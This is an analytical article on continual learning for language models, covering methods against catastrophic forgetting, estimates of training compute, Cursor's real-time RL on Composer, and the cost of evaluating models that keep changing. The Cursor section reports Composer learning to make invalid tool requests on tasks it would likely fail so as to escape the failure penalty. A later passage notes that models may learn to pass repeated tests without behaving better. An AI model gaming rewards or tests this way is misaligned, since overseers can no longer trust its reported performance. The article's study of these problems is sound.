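Adjusting a model's weights to fit new material can make the model much worse at things it used to do well. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights contribute to many abilities, and training on the new material does nothing to preserve the others. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that training on one task after another weakens a model's general abilities, its safety training and its ability to follow instructions.

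One of the oldest remedies is replay, mixing old material in with the new. It can work well for large-scale retraining. Hou and colleagues describe a study in which a small amount of replay and a carefully adjusted learning rate let models of up to 10 billion parameters absorb large new bodies of text with almost no loss of what they had already learned. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model with more experience has more old material to replay, so replay takes more and more training.

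Other remedies limit which weights change. Some penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones.

Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only about a hundred. To teach the model a fact, their method identifies which slots the fact uses and compares them with the slots that ordinary text uses. It then updates the 500 slots most specific to the fact and freezes everything else.

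They used this method to teach the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent with LoRA and 89 per cent when training could change all the weights. The model learned the new facts no better with either of those methods.

In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters. This suggests that a company could use the technique without pretraining a new model. They again found less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning, though the best way to choose the slots depended on the dataset.

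Behrouz and colleagues designed a model, Hope, whose parts change at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every new token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Hope adds layers that update at rates between these two extremes, some often and some rarely. If a fast layer loses information, a slower one may still have it and can help the fast one recover it.

In one test, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. Ordinary models that studied the languages one after the other lost nearly all the benefit of studying them. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as ordinary models that had studied only one language. The test measured memory over a long text, so it doesn't show whether the design could retain months of work.

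Self-distillation uses a model's ability to learn from context to train its weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give one copy of a model a question and an expert's answer, and another copy only the question. The copy without the answer writes a response. Training then adjusts this copy's weights so that, at each word, its predictions move closer to those of the copy that has the answer. Because the model trains on its own responses rather than the expert's, its behaviour changes less and it forgets less.

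With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model learned in turn to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine without losing the earlier skills, while ordinary fine-tuning overwrote them. The researchers also trained the model on material from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. It got 89 per cent of the test questions fully right, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as many FLOP as ordinary fine-tuning, because the model had to generate responses during training.

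O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts (for example, that a certain metal melts when it gets cold), one at a time. They then asked it questions that required it to recall or use the first nineteen.

| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
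|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the same statement, repeated | 1% |
| Distillation on answers from the informed copy | 13% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 27–31% |
| Fine-tuning on 24 varied examples | 46% |

Self-distillation did worse here than plain fine-tuning on varied examples, perhaps because the model had to learn each fact separately. Whether the model kept an old fact depended mostly on how it learned later ones. Training on varied examples helped it keep earlier facts, but someone has to write those examples, and using a model to write them takes additional compute.

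Some of the forgetting may be easy to reverse. In many cases the model failed every question about a fact but still gave the original statement a much higher probability than it did before training. Hou and colleagues describe similar evidence that some apparent forgetting is recoverable.

Better methods may already exist. NEC Labs America's *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026) reports that its RILKE method stays accurate across 1,000 edits to a model's knowledge while preserving general reasoning.

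It is hard to tell how well any of these methods would work on a frontier model, because the test models are small and most of the tests involve facts. Self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model but seven points better on a 14-billion-parameter one, which is a hopeful sign. But Hou and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning caused more forgetting as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

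### Whether the weights need to change

Patel thinks that learning on the job will be the next big advance and that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a company's compute goes to inference. Serving customers reveals what they need and where the model fails, but does little to improve the model, although Cursor's model is an exception.

Patel mainly argues that companies can't simulate most kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works well for coding because a company can copy a codebase a thousand times and have an agent attempt the same task in each, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a business a thousand times. Even online shopping is hard to practise at this scale, because shops block bots. He thinks this helps explain why AI has been slower to master using a computer than writing code. If some skills come only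 from scarce real experience, models will have to learn a lot from each piece of it.

Patel also sets out the opposing view, that enough training on varied tasks will produce models that can learn almost anything within a session. People often say that new employees take six months to become useful. If a model could fit six months of experience into its context, it might not need to change its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such a model to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. The essay also raises the doubt that context may only let a model recombine ideas it already has, whereas new weights could let it form new ones.

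The evidence suggests that giving a model new facts in its context works better than training it on them. In the test on natural disasters, the original model got 91 per cent of the questions right when it could read the relevant article, slightly more than the model that had learned the material through self-distillation. Lin and colleagues accept that looking things up is the natural solution for facts today. They are more interested in skills such as coding, where it is harder to know what to look up.

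Some people in the field therefore distinguish having a very long memory from being able to learn an unfamiliar job. A model with a long, reliable context would remember everything that had happened at work but might still do the job badly. Doing it well might take reinforcement learning on the obscure tasks specific to that job. If so, companies could fairly soon have products with excellent memory that are only modestly more useful than today's.

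Patel illustrates the difference with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told the biologist that training a model for this would be easy. But another lab may prepare its slides differently, and building a training process for every small task in every lab isn't worthwhile. A model could use notes to check what the lab had decided about earlier slides, but it might need practice to tell macrophages from lookalikes itself.

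The distinction also affects which kind of compute companies will need. Longer memory mostly takes inference, while practising an unfamiliar job takes training, possibly a lot of it. Patel speculates that a model could "dream" by building simulations of its workplace and training in them. EfficientZero, a system that plays Atari games, did something similar, playing dozens of simulated games for each step it took in a real one. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human beginner who had spent the same two hours with a new game. He acknowledges that a workplace is far harder to simulate than a game.

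Much of what models learn on the job might need to be trained into them only once. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. A company could train the common lessons into one shared model and use notes, context or separate updates only for what is specific to each customer.

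## How much training compute continual learning would use

A model that learns on the job by updating its weights needs training compute for as long as it stays in use. The amount could range from trivial to more than an AI company has, depending mostly on how much of its customers' work the company trains on.

### An estimate from token counts

The estimate here is illustrative, not a published forecast. Training on one token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter (a weight that the model uses for that token), while processing one when the model is in use takes about 2. *Introspective X Training* (2026) uses the same convention. Epoch AI explains that running a model takes only a forward pass, which computes the output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

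If serving customers takes a share *I* of all compute, and the company trains once on a fraction *f* of the tokens it processes for them, then

learning's share of all compute = 3 × f × I

With I at 40 per cent, the middle of the range that Patel gives in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, training on 1 per cent of the tokens takes 1.2 per cent of the company's compute, and training on 10 per cent takes 12 per cent. Training on all of them would take 120 per cent. Even if the company gave up all its other training and research, the compute left after serving customers would cover only half of the tokens, so the company would have to choose what to learn from.

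Even a small share of the text that a company's models process can be a lot of training data. Dean estimates that OpenAI's models processed about 2 trillion tokens a day in 2024. One per cent of that is about 7 trillion tokens a year, not far below the roughly 10 trillion that Epoch AI says are used to train a modern language model. At OpenAI's 2024 inference spending of $1.8 billion, training once on 1 per cent of the tokens would have cost about $54 million. Training on 9 per cent would have cost about as much as all of OpenAI's final training runs that year, which Epoch AI puts at about $500 million.

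Choosing the sessions also takes compute. If a model that takes a tenth as much compute to run read every session to pick out the useful ones, it would use 4 per cent of the company's compute, more than three times what training on the best 1 per cent of sessions would take. A company that already monitors its traffic for misuse could combine the two jobs, and simple signals, such as whether a user kept the model's work, take almost no compute.

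### What could change the estimate

The formula assumes one pass over each token and the same utilisation for training as for serving. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change and I stays at 40 per cent.

| How the company learns | Compute per token, relative to serving it | Learning from 1% of tokens | Learning from 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 3 times | 1.2% | 12% |
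| Three passes | 9 times | 3.6% | 36% |
| Eight new attempts at each task | 40 times | 16% | 160% |
| One pass, at half of serving's utilisation | 6 times | 2.4% | 24% |
| One pass, at three times serving's utilisation | 1 time | 0.4% | 4% |
| Separate weights for each customer, with as much old material as new | 6 times | 2.4% | 24% |

Reinforcement learning makes the biggest difference to how much compute continual learning would use. The figure of 40 comes from the method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of small chess-playing models. Its algorithm makes eight attempts at each problem. Each token of an attempt takes 10 FLOP per parameter: 2 to generate it, 2 to check it against a reference copy of the model, and 6 to train on it. If a company turned a customer's request into a practice task and made eight attempts as long as the original session,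 it would need 80 FLOP per parameter for every token it served, which is 40 times the 2 FLOP used to generate that token. Learning from the customer's session itself avoids most of this compute, because the model has already made the attempt.

Chip utilisation could raise or lower the estimate. Dean assumes 10 per cent utilisation for serving customers and 30 per cent for training, which would make training on a token take about as much chip time as serving it. But frequent small updates may use chips less efficiently than a long training run, particularly if they include generating new attempts.

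Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* offers a rough check, since it lists what the company charges to fine-tune and run open models. For its model Inkling, a million tokens cost $5.61 to train on, $1.87 to read and $4.68 to generate, so training costs 3 times as much as reading but only 1.2 times as much as generating. If prices are proportional to costs, learning from 10 per cent of customers' tokens would take between 5 and 12 per cent of compute, depending on how much of the customers' work is reading. The training price doubles for sessions of up to 256,000 tokens, so long jobs could cost more to learn from. Agents also reread their earlier work at every step, and the company charges a fifth of the normal reading price for this. Treating reread tokens as new ones in the formula would greatly overestimate the compute needed.

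Giving each customer separate weights takes more compute because the models have to repeat the same training. If a software update breaks something for 10,000 customers, a shared model might learn the fix from ten sessions, but 10,000 separate models would each have to learn it. Each might also need its own replay of old material to avoid forgetting, and the last row of the table includes this replay. Separate weights don't by themselves increase the compute needed to train on each token. They can reduce it, because an algorithm that adjusts only a small add-on can skip about a third of the work.

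### Learning from users at Cursor

Cursor already trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result. It releases the new version to users if the tests show no serious regressions.

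Training once on the tokens from every cycle would probably take little compute by the standards of a frontier company. If each cycle used 5 billion tokens and the model had 30 billion active parameters (both invented figures), this training would occupy about 170 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation.

The gains so far are small. In live tests, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. The reward signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. This supports Patel's view that current methods learn too slowly from experience to teach a model about one user, though Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

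Users' reactions can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor had to correct the rewards each time, so a company that trains its models continually may also need to do research continually.

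### Why continual learning might raise the training share

A company normally pays once to train a model and then pays for inference each time someone uses it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) calculates a model's lifetime compute this way. Continual learning makes part of training an ongoing cost too. It could raise training's share of compute because customers keep supplying useful data, training on that data has immediate benefits, and new methods can be applied directly to a model already in use.

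The stream is large, but it may not stay useful. Thousands of customers ask for similar things, and a model that has learned to do them well gains little from another example. Examples of anything rare or new, such as a change in tax law, remain valuable. These won't run out, because the world keeps changing, but f could fall as the model matures. Feedback may also become scarcer. Most Cursor users react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. They think this feedback will be clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work. Patel imagines a model that works with someone for a week and gets a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end.

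Training on users' work brings benefits quickly. Cursor's users get a better model within hours, whereas the benefits of a pretraining run can take months. But the improvement may not last, because changes to one base model's weights don't carry over to the next. If a company replaces its base model every six months, each update is useful for three months on average. The company can keep the records and train the next model on them, but this takes more compute. Suppose it continually trains on 1 per cent of customers' tokens, and also trains each new base model on the tokens selected over the past year. With two new base models a year, this retraining would raise learning's share of compute from 1.2 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

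An existing model can benefit from better reinforcement learning tasks and, at least in part, from better training data. It usually can't adopt a new model design, although Goyal and colleagues did add memory layers to a finished model. Suppose methods improve tenfold a year. A company that has to fix its methods at the start of a run would get the most effective compute by year's end if it started with about five months left. A company that could adopt each improvement on the day of its discovery would train all year and end up with up to 2.4 times as much effective compute. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every improvement works as well halfway through training as it would from the start.

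Faster adoption of discoveries makes experiments more valuable too, since a discovery made in June would improve the model that same month. Faster adoption removes a reason to delay training, but it does not clearly favour training over experiments in the long run.

The extended rule for dividing compute gives a rough estimate of the overall effect when continual learning is added to the compute that experiments improve. With OpenAI's 2024 spending and β at 0.3, continual learning raises the best share for training, out of training and experiments combined, from 17 per cent to 18 per cent if the company trains once on 1 per cent of customers' tokens, and to 25 per cent if it trains once on 10 per cent. The calculation assumes these amounts of learning and doesn't show whether they would be worthwhile.

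Continual learning may also lead companies to train smaller models for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, far more than it would have used if it wanted only to minimize training compute. A smaller model takes less compute to serve, so with enough use it saves more than the extra training took. If the extra training takes 10²⁴ FLOP and the smaller model saves 10¹¹ FLOP on every token served, the two are equal after 10 trillion tokens. If the company also trains the model on a tenth of those tokens, the smaller model saves compute on that training too, and the break-even point falls to 7.7 trillion tokens.

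### Why training compute might not grow much

Models could learn to get more from each example. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B stores about 35 million times as much information per token in its working memory as training stored in its weights. Stored information isn't the same as learning, but the difference suggests a lot of room for improvement. Some methods already use much less compute than ordinary reinforcement learning. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and gave better results on a mathematics test. Distillation corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning typically gives one score for a whole attempt. The comparison leaves out the compute used to create the stronger model that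 made the corrections. Self-distillation needs no stronger model, so this extra compute might be small.

A rebound effect could cancel these savings if a company responded to them by training on more sessions. Models may also need fewer real examples only because they practise more on each one. Patel suggests that such practice, which he calls "dreaming", could become a fourth way to use more compute, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Suppose the model generated and trained on 30 simulated tokens for each real one, using 8 FLOP per parameter for each simulated token. Learning from 1 per cent of customers' tokens would then take 48 per cent of the company's compute.

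Continual updates could also replace some large training runs, which Chan gives as one reason to want continual learning. The self-distillation tests by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that updates can add skills that a company might otherwise have retrained the model to add. The savings could be large compared with the cost of the updates. GPT-4.5's final run cost OpenAI roughly $390 million, about seven times the $54 million it would have cost to train once on 1 per cent of the tokens OpenAI served in 2024.

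On the other hand, a model that stays useful for longer is worth training more. Suppose ten times as much training cuts inference compute tenfold, and updates let each base model last twice as long. Each model then serves twice as many tokens, so the company should give it about 1.4 times as much initial training. The company trains half as many base models, so its compute for them falls by about 29 per cent. Total training compute would rise only if updates used more than the compute saved on base models.

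A company could instead store what its models learn outside the weights, which uses only inference compute. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) compares the costs of several methods for learning a sequence of tasks. When the researchers used GPT-5.6-Luna through its API, they recorded no GPU time of their own, and the only cost they counted was the charge for generated text.

Thinking Machines' prices suggest when each approach is cheaper. Training Inkling once on a 1,000-token note costs as much as having it reread the note 15 times at the discounted price. One reading is rarely enough to teach a model something lasting, so suppose the training takes 100 times as many tokens of varied examples. It would then cost as much as 1,500 rereadings. It would make sense to train the model on a lesson that applies to millions of requests, but to write a note about one customer's filing system. Sara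 Hooker, a co-founder of the AI company Adaption, considers the balance between training and notes one of the most promising research questions. Hooker (2026) also argues in *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning* that extra compute now brings better returns in inference and other uses than in pretraining larger models.

Companies also have to run experiments to invent better ways for models to learn on the job before they can use those methods widely. Patel thinks the solution may include techniques that nobody knows about yet. Continual learning could therefore lower training's share of compute for a year or two before raising it, as the reasoning methods of late 2024 probably lowered it at OpenAI for a time.

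### The cost of testing a model that keeps changing

In a conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) warned that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a model that doesn't change, and that this could hold back the use of models that do. In slides updated in February 2026, Chan added that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually.

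The cost of evaluation depends on the number of model versions. If a full evaluation needed a billion output tokens (an invented figure), it would cost $4,680 at Thinking Machines' price for Inkling.

| Models | Updates | Versions a year | Cost of testing every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Monthly | 12 | $56,000 |
| One shared model | Every five hours | 1,752 | $8.2 million |
| One for each of 10,000 customers | Daily | 3.65 million | $17 billion |
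| One for each of 500 companies | Every minute | 263 million | $1.2 trillion |

The last row follows one of Chan's scenarios, in which every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business from minute to minute. A large AI company would need little compute to test one shared model, even if it updated the model several times a day. Testing a separate model for each customer could take more compute than training the models. The table leaves out the people who look for dangerous behaviour by hand, and they can't examine a new version every five hours.

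Testing is inference that produces knowledge about a model, so it fits better with experiments than with training. Heavy testing would therefore lower training's share of compute. However, Chan points out that companies also use reinforcement learning to make models behave well, and that this is too expensive to repeat constantly. If every five-hour update required a new $2 million post-training run, the total would be $3.5 billion a year, all of it training compute. Cursor's experience suggests that small updates don't need a full repeat for ordinary coding, but it is little evidence of whether a model would keep refusing dangerous requests.

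Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware and passes its other tests before release. Over the next six months, it learns from its users, including security researchers, and its behavior drifts from that of the version that passed. Systems that learn by keeping notes can have similar problems. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that evaluators should follow how systems change over time, including those that keep their memories outside the weights.

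Companies could do less testing by updating their models less often. This would not necessarily reduce the compute used for learning, because one large weekly update can use the same customer data as 34 updates made five hours apart. However, the model would then learn from the work of an older version of itself, which Jackson and colleagues try to avoid because it makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far.

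Tests that use less compute would help too. Chan suggests classifiers that monitor a model while it works, including some that read its internal activity and use a fraction of the compute of a separate language model. Another option is to check that behavior stays constant where it should. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan doubts that these methods are enough, and warns that a model that takes the same tests repeatedly may learn to pass them without behaving better elsewhere.

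### Agent-2 in *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain never really finishes training its model Agent-2. By January 2027, OpenBrain updates the model's weights every day, training it on a growing collection of video games, coding problems and research tasks, and on data that the previous day's version generated. In Dean's compute forecast for the same scenario, however, training runs fall from 40 per cent of all compute in 2026 to 20 per cent in late 2027.

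The two are consistent partly because continuous learning replaces pretraining instead of adding to it. Post-training rises from 24 per cent of all compute in 2026 to 27 per cent in early 2027, when Agent-2 is learning every day, while pretraining falls from 16 per cent to 3 per cent.

Dean also counts the generation of synthetic data separately from training. Much of the data Agent-2 learns from is synthetic, so a good part of the compute used for its learning is not counted as training. Training and synthetic data together drop only slightly, from 60 per cent of compute in 2026 to 57 per cent in early 2027, then fall to 42 per cent by the end of 2027 as experiments use a larger share.

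Training's share of compute falls, but the amount of training per month rises by about half. Agent-2's training takes about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP over roughly a year. Agent-3 adds 10²⁸ FLOP in about five months, and Agent-4 adds another 10²⁸ in about four.

OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 to itself, so the model isn't learning from customers. Learning from them would have added little to the share of compute used for training, because customers use only 13 per cent of OpenBrain's compute in late 2027, and training once on a tenth of their tokens would take about 4 per cent. The company's own research agents could be a bigger source of experience. They use 6 per cent of its compute, and training once on everything they read and write would take 18 per cent, almost as much as Dean allocates to all post-training at that point.
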